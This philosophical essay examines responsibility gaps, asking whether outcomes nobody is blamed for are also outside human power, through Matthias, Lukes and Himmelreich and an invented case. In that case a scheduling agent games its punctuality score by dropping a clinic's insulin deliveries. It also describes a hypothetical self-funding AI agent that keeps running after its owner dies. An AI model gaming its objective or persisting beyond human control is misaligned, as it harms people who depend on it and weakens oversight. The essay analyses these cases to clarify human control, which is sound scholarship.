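# Responsibility gaps and human power over autonomous AI

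## The responsibility gap and the question it raises about power

A responsibility gap arises when an artificial agent causes a harm for which blame seems fitting, but no human can fairly be blamed. Philosophers of technology discuss such gaps for self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and autonomous weapons, and philosophers who study groups discuss a similar problem for companies and states. The usual explanation is that no human had enough control over what the machine did. This raises a question about power, namely whether an outcome that nobody is responsible for is also one that nobody could have brought about or stopped.

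The definition above follows Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) in *Artificial agents*. They deny that anything satisfies it and prefer to speak of control gaps, in which an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. A responsibility gap requires both halves of the definition. When a storm flattens a house, nobody is to blame, but Da Silva (2024) points out in *Responsibility Gaps* that all sides of the debate agree blame would be out of place there, so there is no gap.

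### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). On his account, to judge a person responsible is to think either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a proper target of attitudes such as resentment, gratitude, censure and praise. He holds that it is just to judge her responsible only if she had control over her behaviour and its consequences. To have control, she must know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to choose freely, based on those facts, among a suitable set of alternatives.

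Ordinary machines fit this scheme well. The manufacturer specifies in the manual what a device will do in normal operation, and so transfers control to the operator, who can predict the device and decide how to use it. She is responsible if she burns her house down with a candle, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles don't explode in normal use. Even with ordinary machines, there are cases in which nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Matthias would blame nobody, and society absorbs the loss.

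Now suppose the vehicle has a program that learns. It stores images of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was, and uses them to steer. It falls into a hole again, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the fatal decision rested partly on data the vehicle gathered after it reached Mars. Matthias gives a similar example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The maker may be able to prove that the algorithm will eventually converge on the shortest overall waiting time. But the maker could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait, so Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold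 the maker responsible for it. Good average performance does not solve the problem, because it does not rule out a single error for which someone wants an answer.

These examples rest on an account of how programmers lost control in stages. A programmer who writes every statement herself can inspect the whole program, and every error in it is hers. With a rule-based expert system, she no longer controls the order in which the machine applies the rules, but she can still read and correct them. A neural network has a large matrix of weights instead of readable rules, so she can learn what it contains only by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the results, and this training continues while the system is in use. The weights keep changing, so the tests go out of date, and the designer has to permit errors because the system learns by making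 them. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the software, which puts a further layer of machine-made code between her and the product. Finally, an autonomous agent acts out of her sight, so she may learn of a fault too late to intervene. Some of the control she loses passes to the environment in which the machine keeps learning.

Adding a human supervisor does not always solve the problem. The machine may have information that the supervisor lacks, or it may run too fast for the supervisor to follow, as with a controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. Matthias also describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas. The program is needed because these areas have no senior pathologist, so no expert is available to check each diagnosis.

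Society must therefore either stop using such machines or face a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge. Matthias thinks stopping is unrealistic, because simpler machines cannot manage planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis, and most citizens would not accept leaving those tasks undone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this view fatalism. They object that the problem is older than learning machines, because bureaucracies and companies also produce harms for which every individual has a good excuse.

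Two details of Matthias's argument bear on power. In a footnote, he allows that the lift's maker may still be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual does not properly advertise their dangers. The maker cannot control a particular wait on the 34th floor, but he still decides whether to sell the lifts. The dilemma also assumes that people acting together could do without learning machines, however unattractive that would be. A society with that option has some power over whether these harms occur at all, even if none of its members can foresee the next one.

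### The control condition and the knowledge condition

Matthias groups together two requirements that philosophers usually keep separate. The control condition requires that a person had enough control over an outcome for blame to be fair. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what her conduct would lead to. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had control, since he was free to leave the button alone. But if he took it for a light switch, he did not know what he was doing, and it seems wrong to blame him.

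Most philosophers hold that this excuse fails, at least in part, when the ignorance is culpable, as it would be if a conspicuous sign above the button warned that it activates the treadmill and John did not bother to read it. The usual test is therefore whether he could reasonably have foreseen the harm, even if he did not. Philosophers call it tracing when blame for a later outcome rests on an earlier choice in this way. Tracing also applies when someone lacks control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention a drunk person who cannot control what he does now but could have prevented the mishap while sober.

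Some philosophers treat knowledge as a component of control rather than a separate condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, and Matthias's wording puts him close to them. If the conditions are separate, a blameless John had control over Mary's fall but lacked knowledge, whereas if knowledge is part of control, he lacked both. So "nobody had control" can mean either that nobody was able to act differently or only that nobody could see a reason to.

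### Blame, answerability and liability

"Responsible" can describe several relations between a person and a harm. The definition of a responsibility gap concerns blame, and a person is to blame when she did wrong and has no excuse. A person is answerable for an outcome when others may rightly ask her to explain it and respond to it, whether or not she is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "moral accountability" for something very close to answerability. They describe a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system and cannot give a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. The doctor fails to answer for the diagnosis even if nothing has gone wrong. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty, and it need not depend on fault. For example, an employer can be liable for what an employee did.

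A remedy for one of these shortfalls may leave another in place. Da Silva points out that a law can make someone pay for a harm they were not morally responsible for, which compensates the victim but still leaves nobody to blame. This also exposes a weakness in Matthias's argument. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together and claims that the argument threatens both, but it threatens liability only where the law ties liability to fault or control. If a rule makes the owner of a lift pay for any harm the lift causes, the owner must pay even for harm they could not have predicted, although one may still ask whether the rule is fair.

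### A clinic runs out of insulin

The following case is invented, and in it any of these relations could hold without the others. A haulage firm carries parcels from a depot to several dozen villages. It buys a learning agent from a software vendor to do its scheduling. Each night the agent plans the next day's routes, and each day it receives a score for punctuality and fuel use. Nobody instructed it to serve every village, because human schedulers had never needed the instruction. Over several weeks the agent learns that dropping small rural stops raises its score. One of the stops it drops is a clinic with no other supplier. The clinic's insulin stays at the depot, and the clinic runs out.

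Several people had some influence over this outcome. The vendor's engineers built and tested the agent. The firm's operations manager chose the score, and he can switch the agent off at any time, which brings back an old fixed timetable with a stop in every village. A dispatcher can add a stop to a route if a driver agrees to make it. All of them look at weekly averages, which have improved. Suppose also that none of them was careless, because nothing they knew gave them reason to check whether a village was being missed. Some philosophers would reject this supposition, since a firm that delivers medicine should perhaps check that the medicine arrives.

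### Power as an ability

Power here means an ability, which a person can have without using. Judgments of responsibility typically involve both the ability and its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* offers the first approximation that to judge a person responsible is to think that she has certain powers and that her behaviour came from exercising them. Some definitions of control mention only the ability. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition that A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. By that standard, the manager's control over the agent is crude, because he can turn it off but can't steer it to a particular set of routes.

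A well-known thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt shows why bringing about an outcome must also be distinguished from being able to prevent it. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can make him do it, but Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones brings the act about but could not have prevented it, because Black had the power to ensure it. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is still responsible, though critics dispute whether the story really leaves Jones without an alternative.

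More exactly, power to prevent an outcome means having a course of action that rules it out whatever others do. The manager has this power in the insulin case only if the drivers cannot refuse to follow the old timetable, so we assume they cannot. The dispatcher does not have it alone, and neither does any driver, because without her he has no stop at the clinic and no parcel to deliver there. Together they could have delivered the insulin, so they have joint power to prevent the shortage. A clerk at the depot is in the opposite position to the manager. She could cause the shortage by destroying the insulin, but she could not prevent one by loading it onto a van, because the van might never stop at the clinic.

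A power gap is an outcome that no human, alone or with others, had the power to bring about or prevent. The words "with others" exclude many cases. For example, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a gap in blame for an avoidable road crash that nobody could individually predict or prevent. If several people could have avoided the crash together, it may be a responsibility gap but not a power gap.

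### The symmetry claim

The symmetry claim is that when no human answers for an outcome, no human controls it either. If "answers for" means "is to blame for", the claim is that every responsibility gap is a power gap.

The symmetry claim is that someone who cannot fairly be blamed for an outcome did not control it. It is easy to confuse with its converse, the control condition, under which no one can fairly be blamed for what they did not control. The symmetry claim does not follow from the control condition, because blame can be unfair for other reasons, most obviously ignorance. Anyone who defends the claim needs a further premise, for instance that knowledge is part of control. The manager's case tests that premise. He had the switch every day for weeks but no reason to touch it. Either he had power over the clinic's supply and did not know that he should use it, or an ability he had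 no reason to use gave him no power over the insulin.

Whether the symmetry claim is true affects whether what an AI system does for people counts as something in their power. In most weeks the agent moves parcels more cheaply than the firm's own schedulers did. This could mean that the firm can now do more, or that it has handed over part of what it used to do. If the symmetry claim is true, the fact that nobody would be to blame for a failed delivery is evidence that the delivery was in nobody's power, and people reduce what they themselves can do each time they pass a task to such a system on those terms. If the claim is false, that inference is a mistake with practical consequences. The villagers would hear that nobody was to blame and conclude that nobody could have helped, even though the manager could have intervened with the switch on his desk.

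There are four competing positions on these questions. The first is that the two gaps coincide, so that when no human is responsible for what a machine does, no human controls it either. This fits the link that the political theorist Steven Lukes drew between power and responsibility. The second is that neither gap exists, because people who delegate a task to a machine keep both control over what it does and responsibility for it. The third, which conflicts with the first two, is that someone can rightly be held responsible for an outcome that no one controlled. The fourth is that people can have power over an outcome for which no one is responsible.

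## The view that the two gaps come together

On this view, if no human is to blame for a harm, then no human could have brought it about or prevented it. One reason to hold this view is that philosophers who argue for responsibility gaps usually begin by claiming that humans lack control over the machine, so they already accept a loss of power. Another comes from Steven Lukes, who holds that the powerful are the people whom others can hold responsible. This suggests that where nobody is responsible, nobody has power.

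### The argument from missing control

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, give a compact version of the reasoning behind responsibility gaps. We can't blame the machine, because it lacks the capacities that would make it a proper subject of praise, blame or punishment. We can't hold any human responsible either, because no human controls the machine or can predict its behaviour. The part of the reasoning that concerns humans has this form:

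1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she had control over it.
2. No human had control over the outcome that the machine caused.
3. Therefore, no human is to blame for that outcome.

If "control" in step 2 means any power to bring about or prevent the outcome, alone or with others, then step 2 is the claim that there is a power gap. Anyone who uses this argument to establish a responsibility gap has already accepted a power gap and does not need to infer it from the absence of blame.

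This is a serious point in favour of the symmetry claim, because so many authors argue this way. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) attributes responsibility gaps directly to a lack of control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that autonomous AI's unpredictable conduct makes control harder and perhaps impossible, which breaks the causal link between a harm and a specific human. Someone who thinks humans kept power over such a harm has to reject step 2, and then needs another reason to think nobody is to blame.

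Responsibility gaps can also arise for other reasons, and the argument does not cover those gaps. For example, nobody may be to blame for a harm because nobody could have foreseen it. Prediction is different from control, since a person who cannot predict a machine may still be able to switch it off. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke mention prediction only in brackets, beside control, which makes it easy to treat the two as one requirement. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites Selbst's proposal that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. That could be true even of a system with a perfectly reliable off switch.

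It also matters what people lack control over. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, the robot pet Sony began selling in 1999, that changes its own gait to improve its performance. It finds that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping around an apartment it runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who turned the robot on, or nobody. The parents had no control over the robot's gait, but they could have prevented the collision by leaving the robot off while the child was in the room. So step 2 is true of the galloping but not of the injury, which is what a power gap concerns.

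### Lukes on power and responsibility

Lukes (2005), in *Power*, starts from the very broad idea that having power means being able to make, receive or resist a change. He thinks political scientists were wrong to equate power with winning disputes, because that confuses an ability with its use. Equating power with resources is also a mistake. The United States had military superiority in Vietnam, but this did not give it power there.

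Human powers are typically two-way, meaning that a person who has everything she needs to act can still choose not to. Lukes contrasts them with natural powers, such as fire's power to burn wood. Groups can have two-way powers too, provided they can coordinate well enough to act.

Lukes draws on the philosopher Peter Morriss to explain why people need a concept of power. One purpose is practical, since people want to know who can help or harm them. Another is moral. Morriss thinks the connection between power and responsibility is "essentially negative", because people can escape responsibility by showing that they lacked power. An alibi, for example, shows that the suspect could not have committed the crime. Morriss's point is close to the control condition, stated in terms of power.

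Lukes thinks Morriss does not go far enough. When we decide who in a society is powerful, we have to pick out some of the many influences on an outcome, and he thinks we do this by asking whom we can hold responsible. His example is the shortage of decent, affordable housing in large cities. To the extent that the shortage results from the uncoordinated choices of renters, buyers, lenders and developers, he regards it as structural, not as the result of anyone's power. But landlords who discriminate, politicians who ignore problems they could remedy, and other identifiable people could make a difference by acting differently. He writes that it makes sense to see these people as "powerful because responsible". The political scientist Clarissa Hayward replies that this leaves out constraints that people could change even though no one is at fault for them.

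In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a debate between Hayward and Lukes, Lukes uses Hurricane Katrina to show why he wants to keep power and responsibility together. As New Orleans flooded in 2005, the federal government was slow to send troops. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. Paul McHale, one of his assistant secretaries, conceded that the Pentagon could physically have moved combat forces into the city without the governor's consent, but asked whether anyone would have wanted that on their conscience. A sheriff in Michigan ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending help. Lukes infers that people can reasonably disagree about where an official's power ends. He also points out that officials who want to escape responsibility have a motive to blame the system, and he thinks tying power to responsibility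 keeps attention on what they could have done.

The phrase "powerful because responsible" lets us infer power from responsibility. If a landlord is responsible for the shortage, he has power over it. By itself, this only repeats Morriss's point, since it implies that a landlord without power over the shortage is not responsible for it. The symmetry claim needs the opposite inference, from power to responsibility. Lukes appears to accept this too, since he writes that the power of the powerful consists in their being both capable of affecting other people's interests and responsible for doing so. If responsibility is part of what power is, then nobody has power over an outcome for which nobody is responsible.

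That argument would show little if it depended only on a definition, but Lukes adds a condition that gives it more substance. He allows that the effects of power can be unintended and even unforeseen, but he says they must be foreseeable. He does not discuss machines, but we can apply this condition to the manager of the haulage firm, whose scheduling agent dropped the clinic from its routes. If the manager could have foreseen that the agent might do this, he should have checked, so he is to blame and there is no responsibility gap. If he could not have foreseen it, the shortage was not an effect of his power. Either way, he did not have power over a harm for which nobody is to blame. The two gaps would then go together because the unforeseeability that excuses the manager also puts the outcome beyond his power.

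This is probably the best argument for the symmetry claim, but someone who could have foreseen an outcome is not always to blame for it. Perhaps the manager could have foreseen the shortage only by checking every stop on every route each morning, which may be more than anyone could reasonably ask of him. In that case the shortage was foreseeable, so Lukes's condition does not rule out that he had power over it, but he is not to blame.

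The word "responsible" also raises a difficulty. In his exchange with Hayward, Lukes distinguishes moral responsibility, which involves praise and blame, from political responsibility, which involves calling people to account. He says that people can be politically responsible, by virtue of their office, for solving problems they did not cause. He describes those who can help to remedy such problems as responsible to that extent, "and thus powerful". In this sense, the villagers could hold the manager responsible for getting insulin to the clinic without blaming him for the shortage. So the responsibility that Lukes connects with power is often closer to answerability than to blame. His view may support the claim that where someone has power, someone can answer, but to get from a responsibility gap to a power gap we would need the claim that where someone has power, someone is to blame, which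 his view does not support.

### The conditional and its converse

Even if a lack of control means that someone is not to blame, we can infer a lack of control from a lack of blame only after ruling out every other reason why that person might not be to blame. Similarly, a car with no fuel won't start, but a car that won't start may have a full tank and a flat battery, so we have to rule out other faults before concluding that the tank is empty.

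Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list those reasons. Besides control and knowledge, they require that the person be a moral agent. Even someone who meets all three conditions may have a defence. A justification is an overriding obligation, as when someone breaks a promise to help a friend move house because her mother needs urgent care. An excuse is a fact about the situation, such as coercion, dizziness or ignorance that is not the person's fault. Young children are exempt because they cannot yet respond adequately to moral reasons.

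With this list, we can write out a valid argument from the absence of blame to the absence of power:

1. A person is to blame for a harm if she is a moral agent, had enough control over the harm, knew or should have known what her conduct would lead to, and had no justification or other excuse.
2. No human is to blame for this harm.
3. Every human who might have affected the harm was a moral agent, knew or should have known what her conduct would lead to, and had no justification or other excuse.
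4. Therefore, no human had enough control over the harm to be to blame for it.
5. If no human had enough control over a harm to be to blame for it, no human had any power over it, alone or with others.
6. Therefore, no human had any power over this harm.

The control condition is a much weaker assumption than step 1. It makes control necessary for blame, whereas step 1 lists conditions that are together sufficient for it. The rest of the argument depends on steps 3 and 5, which we can test on the haulage case.

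**Knowledge.** In the original story, the manager had the switch but no reason to use it, and his ignorance was not his fault. That makes step 3 false, so the argument does not show that he lacked power. We could try to make the step true by changing the story so that a nurse at the clinic telephones him a week before the insulin runs out, and he does nothing. He would then have the knowledge, but he would also be to blame, so there would be no responsibility gap from which to infer that he lacked power.

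The inference works better for the dispatcher. Suppose she, rather than the manager, hears from the nurse. She can't reach the manager, and every driver refuses to make the stop. She knew about the problem and needs no justification, yet she is not to blame. We can correctly infer that she could not have prevented the shortage on her own, but we can't infer from this what she and a driver could have done together. They had joint power to prevent the shortage, and the drivers are now candidates for blame.

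The nurse's call also bears on Lukes's condition that effects must be foreseeable. The manager learns something from the call, but he doesn't gain a new switch. If he can restore the old timetable after the call, he could also have restored it the day before. Ignorance does take away an ability from someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe. She can turn the dial to any number, including the right ones, but she can't open the safe at will. The manager, by contrast, knew exactly what his switch did before the call, and lacked only a reason to press it.

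A defender of symmetry could reply that power to prevent a shortage means being able to prevent it on purpose, which the manager could not do while he knew nothing about it. The word "power" can have that meaning. But then the manager gains his power over the clinic's supply only when the nurse rings him. This makes the concept much less useful for the practical purpose that Morriss described, because the nurse needs to know who can help before she rings anyone. For the same reason, Lukes's condition works better as a test of which effects we should count as someone's exercise of power than as a test of what that person was able to do.

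The manager could also be blameless because his choice was justified. Suppose the nurse reaches him, but the agent's routes also carry blood to a regional hospital, and under the old timetable it would arrive too late to save several patients. He leaves the agent running and the clinic runs out of insulin. He had the power to prevent the shortage and knew about it, but he is not to blame, so the inference from "no blame" to "no control" fails here too. This case does not refute the symmetry claim, however, because that claim concerns only responsibility gaps, and there is no such gap here: once the villagers learn about the hospital, blame no longer seems fitting. The manager who never heard from the nurse is a bigger problem for the claim, because the villagers may still feel that somebody ought to be to blame for the empty shelf.

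### The threshold problem

If nobody is to blame for some harm, and neither ignorance nor justification explains why, it follows only that nobody had enough control to be blamed. Matthias defines the responsibility gap as a case in which nobody has "enough control" over the machine's actions to assume responsibility for them. He also says that an operator with reduced control bears less responsibility or none. So control comes in degrees, and someone can have a good deal of it without having enough to be blamed.

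Although nobody has a real scale for measuring control, let *c* be the degree of control a person had over an outcome, from 0 to 1, and let *t* be the degree that blame requires. If she meets every other condition for blame and is still not to blame, then *c* < *t*. A power gap requires *c* = 0, both for each person and for every group of people who could have acted together. If *t* is 0.6, a person with *c* = 0.5 is not to blame but still had substantial control over the outcome.

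A defender of symmetry might respond by lowering *t*, so that even slight control is enough for blame. Then *c* < *t* comes close to *c* = 0, and the inference becomes much safer. But a low threshold also makes many more people candidates for blame, which would leave few responsibility gaps and so few cases where the inference applies.

The lung-cancer program shows how much power a person can have with less control than responsibility requires. Matthias explains that its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took much less care to avoid false alarms, so in doubtful cases it reports that cancer cells are present. False alarms can cause patients serious financial, practical and emotional trouble, but Matthias thinks the choice was correct, and that it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a wrong diagnosis if people knew the machine's limits beforehand. The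 programmer had no control over what the program would conclude about any particular patient. Yet he had considerable power over the patients of a district, because he decided whether the program's errors would fall mainly on people with cancer or on people without it.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* sets a far higher standard of control than Matthias does, since it bases the gap on users, developers, deployers and third parties lacking "complete control" over an AI agent's autonomous behaviour. They do lack it, but people rarely have complete control over anything. A driver doesn't have complete control over her car on a wet road, and we still blame her if she was speeding. So a lack of complete control does not rule out blame, and it certainly does not rule out power.

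A formal version of the threshold appears in the work of Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, who model groups of humans and AI agents that influence one another. They score an AI agent's autonomy on several scales. One score reflects how often the agent acts outside the range that its human supervisor would approve, and another reflects how far its information is independent of the supervisor's. They then state four requirements for any scheme that assigns responsibility to individuals:

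- Nobody bears responsibility without having contributed causally to the outcome.
- Nobody bears more responsibility than their ability to predict the outcome allows.
- For every type of outcome, at least one agent bears more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to full responsibility for every type of outcome.

Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that no such scheme can meet all four requirements when humans and machines form a feedback loop and the product of the two autonomy scores exceeds a threshold for every AI agent. That threshold is always below 1, the score for full autonomy. In their model, then, responsibility becomes impossible to assign properly while the machines' behaviour may still depend partly on humans. They acknowledge that the theorem holds only under the model's assumptions. But if it applies to real systems, it counts against the symmetry claim, because individual accountability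 breaks down before human influence reaches zero.

A further complication in the haulage case is that the manager's control over the agent differs from his power over the shortage. He has only crude control over the agent, and we might well think it unfair to blame him for the routes it chooses. But he can use his switch to prevent the shortage completely. Someone can therefore have little control over a machine and still have full power to prevent a particular harm that it causes.

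The dispatcher's power is more limited because she can add the stop only if a driver agrees. Lukes would call her ability context-bound, meaning that it depends on current circumstances, whereas the manager's switch works whatever the drivers want. He also counts people as more powerful if they can decide a wider range of issues. These are sensible ways to compare people's power, and they allow that someone with less power can still have some.

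### When the machine holds the power

If people lose control over an outcome, something else may gain it. Matthias writes that the designer gradually transfers control to the machine, and that we must attribute some of the machine's errors to it rather than to its designer or operator. But a machine can control an outcome without being a fit target of blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish minimal agents, which have something like beliefs and aims and can decide and act on their own, from moral agents, which can also respond to moral considerations. They treat most autonomous machines as minimal agents and compare them to young children. A two-year-old who gets hold of a box of insulin may determine whether anyone can use it, but nobody would blame her for pouring it away.

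The scheduling agent is in a similar position. Each night it decides whether a van will stop at the clinic, but it cannot treat a patient's need for insulin as a moral reason. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) observes that if we deny moral agency to autonomous systems, there is a commonly acknowledged responsibility gap for their decisions. Neither the machine nor any human is then responsible, but the machine still has power because it determines what happens.

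The symmetry claim is about human power, so an agent's power over an outcome for which no one is responsible is not a counterexample. Suppose the manager had no switch, the drivers had to follow the agent's plan, and nobody else could have gotten insulin to the clinic or stopped the firm from using the agent. Then no human would be to blame for the shortage, and none would have had power over it, as the symmetry claim predicts. The agent's power does not change this, because it gives no human a way to prevent the shortage.

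Lukes would probably describe the situation differently. If being responsible is part of having power, a machine that nobody can hold responsible has no power, however much it controls. The agent would instead be one of the circumstances that limit what people can do, like a blocked road. This disagreement makes no practical difference to the villagers, who want to know whether any human could have got the insulin through.

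Humans also don't always lose the power over an outcome that a machine gains. The word "transfer" can obscure this, because someone who transfers a parcel no longer has it. In a driving school's car with two brake pedals, for example, the learner and the instructor can each stop the car. The haulage firm gave its agent the power to plan routes, and its manager kept the power to replace those plans. He would have lost that power if the firm had thrown away the old timetable or dismissed the drivers who knew the roads.

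The best candidate for a case with both gaps is a hypothetical in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025). An AI agent earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, but the agent keeps running, and years later it does something harmful. There is no living owner to blame, and if a worldwide network of volunteers wrote the underlying code, tracing liability to any of them may be practically impossible. No human is giving the agent instructions, and perhaps no human knows that it is still running.

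Their proposed remedy, however, suggests that people would still have some power over the agent. Leibo and colleagues compare it to a ship. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay for the harm it caused, even when its owner is out of reach. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an ownerless agent's funds or order the "arrest" of its core software. If officials could do this in time, they and the court would have joint power to prevent the agent's next harmful act. They would lack this power if they could not find the agent, or if copies were running where no cooperating authority could reach them. Even then, the owner would have had power over the agent while he was alive, because he could have prevented everything it did after his death by shutting it down or not launching it.

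## The view that people who delegate keep both control and responsibility

On this view, delegating a task to a machine is like delegating it to a subordinate. The person who delegates no longer performs each step but still controls the outcome and is responsible for it, so there is neither a power gap nor a responsibility gap. Defenders reject the premise that no human controls what an autonomous machine does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call people who dismiss the responsibility gap as a false problem "deflationists" and object that they underestimate what AI changes about blame. Defenders therefore have to explain what kind of control a person keeps after delegating and whether it is enough for responsibility.

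### A commander and an autonomous weapon

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) imagines a drone that chooses its own targets. Its commander orders it to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender, mistaking them for legitimate targets. If a human had decided to bomb them, that person would probably be responsible, but no human did. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks it would be wrong to hold the commander responsible, because she did not control the drone's decision.

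Himmelreich says that a responsibility gap exists when three things are true:

- A minimal agent, such as the drone, does something.
- Nobody is responsible for it.
- If a human had done the same thing, that human would be responsible.

He concedes that this definition may be too broad, since an animal could also meet it. He counts a commander as responsible if she is answerable, even if she is not to blame.

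He then gives a condition that is sufficient for control. A person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose the commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time. The weapon would bomb the compound if she gave the order and not otherwise, so she controls the bombing. Commanders therefore sometimes control what autonomous weapons do. The patrol case is harder because, in similar situations, the drone might have bombed a different target or none. Himmelreich therefore accepts that the commander does not control whether it bombs these particular soldiers. He thinks she does control a broader outcome, in which the drone is on patrol and bombs either some target or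 no target. He calls this a probabilistic outcome, and says that by controlling it she controls a risk of harm.

The commander controls less than this broader outcome suggests. Any drone on patrol will bomb either some target or none, so she controls only whether it goes on patrol. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer can't choose the victim, but he controls whether one of them dies, whereas the commander can't ensure that the drone bombs anyone. Even so, sending out an armed drone is a serious decision, and we often hold people responsible for taking risks.

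Himmelreich understates the commander's power. His test for control has two parts, and the bombing of the surrendering soldiers fails only one of them. The commander had no order that would have made the drone bomb them in every similar situation, but the drone could not have bombed them if she had kept it on the ground. Himmelreich assumes that no other commander is in charge of the same region, so she could have prevented the bombing even though she did not control it in his sense. That is enough to show that there was no power gap. The manager of the haulage firm is in a similar position, because running the agent did not guarantee the shortage, but using his switch would have prevented it.

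The assumption of a single commander matters. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, discuss an example from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson in which three people, unaware of each other, pour a substance into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it. None of the three could have kept the lake clean alone, because the other two doses would still have poisoned it, so none of them passes Himmelreich's test. Yet we are inclined to hold all three responsible, and any two of them could have prevented the poisoning by holding back. Van de Poel and Sand suggest a weaker test, which a person passes if their action makes a difference in at least one scenario, though they suspect it may be too weak. Himmelreich offers only a sufficient condition for control, so the example doesn't refute him, but it does mean that failing his test is not evidence of powerlessness.

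The case for the commander's responsibility is less complete. Himmelreich describes a mountain rescue commander who orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber. The attempt fails, and the climber and a ranger die. He thinks we can call on the commander to answer for taking the risk, and perhaps to apologise, even if she is not to blame. She would be to blame if she had been negligent or reckless.

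Himmelreich applies the same reasoning to the drone's commander. She could not foresee this particular mistake, but anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes misidentify its targets. Armies test their weapons and tell commanders how often the weapons fail. He also thinks we should expect people to know more when the stakes are higher. So the commander probably can't escape responsibility by pleading ignorance.

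This makes her answerable, but it doesn't follow that anyone is to blame. Suppose she studied the test results, had good reasons for the mission and knew that the error rate was very low. A defender of this view could say that blame does not fit here, because a careful human pilot might have made the same mistake without being to blame. That reply works only for mistakes that careful humans make. If the soldiers were waving a large white flag that any competent pilot would have seen, a human pilot who bombed them would be to blame, but the commander would not be, because she took a reasonable risk. This leaves a responsibility gap with respect to blame, even though the commander could have prevented the bombing and can be asked to answer for it.

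Himmelreich's argument also applies only to commanders who have a real choice about deploying the weapon. If the commander's superiors had ordered her to launch the drone and would have launched it themselves had she refused, they, not she, would have had the power to prevent the bombing.

### Giving up the steps to get the result

Himmelreich argues that people keep some control when they delegate. Ezio Di Nucci goes further, claiming that they can gain control by delegating. In *The Control Paradox* (2020), he points out that people often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear that the technology is taking control away from them. In a passage that van de Poel and Sand quote, he argues that software is better than we are at controlling cars and many other things. He concludes that if we care about control, we should let the software have it.

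People who delegate give up control over some things and gain control over others. The passenger in a self-driving car gives up control over steering and braking, but if the software drives better than she does, she gains control over whether she arrives safely. The title of one of Di Nucci's chapters, "From controlling to (having) control", suggests a similar contrast between operating something and having it under control. He had already argued in *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014) that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines. In his view, the difficult task is working out how much people can safely delegate.

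The definition of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) supports Di Nucci. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. This does not require control over the AI system itself. Control over things is not enough, because a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry. They add that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. For example, the haulage firm could lose control over its routes but keep control over whether parcels arrive.

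This works only if the person who delegates can tell whether the result is likely to come about and can act if it isn't. According to the philosopher Robert Goodin, whom van de Poel and Sand also quote, a person who sees to it that something happens must satisfy herself that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process is still working, and change or replace it if it no longer seems likely to succeed. She doesn't have to bring the result about herself.

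By this standard, the haulage manager saw to it that deliveries were punctual on average, because he read the weekly figures and could have replaced the agent if they had got worse. He did not see to it that the clinic had insulin, but he could have done so by checking the clinic's deliveries and restoring the timetable when they stopped. Delegating gave him more control over costs without taking away his power over the insulin supply.

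Delegation can also give one party more control while leaving another with less. Suppose software reduces fatal crashes from ten in every million journeys to two, but a human driver would have avoided both of the remaining crashes. A transport ministry that wants fewer deaths now has more control over the total, but the two people who die had less control over their own journeys than if they had been driving. Di Nucci extends his paradox to politics, where voters delegate power to representatives and can end up feeling disempowered. The comparison is apt because a country can get better policies from its experts while many of its citizens lose influence over those policies.

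### Meaningful human control

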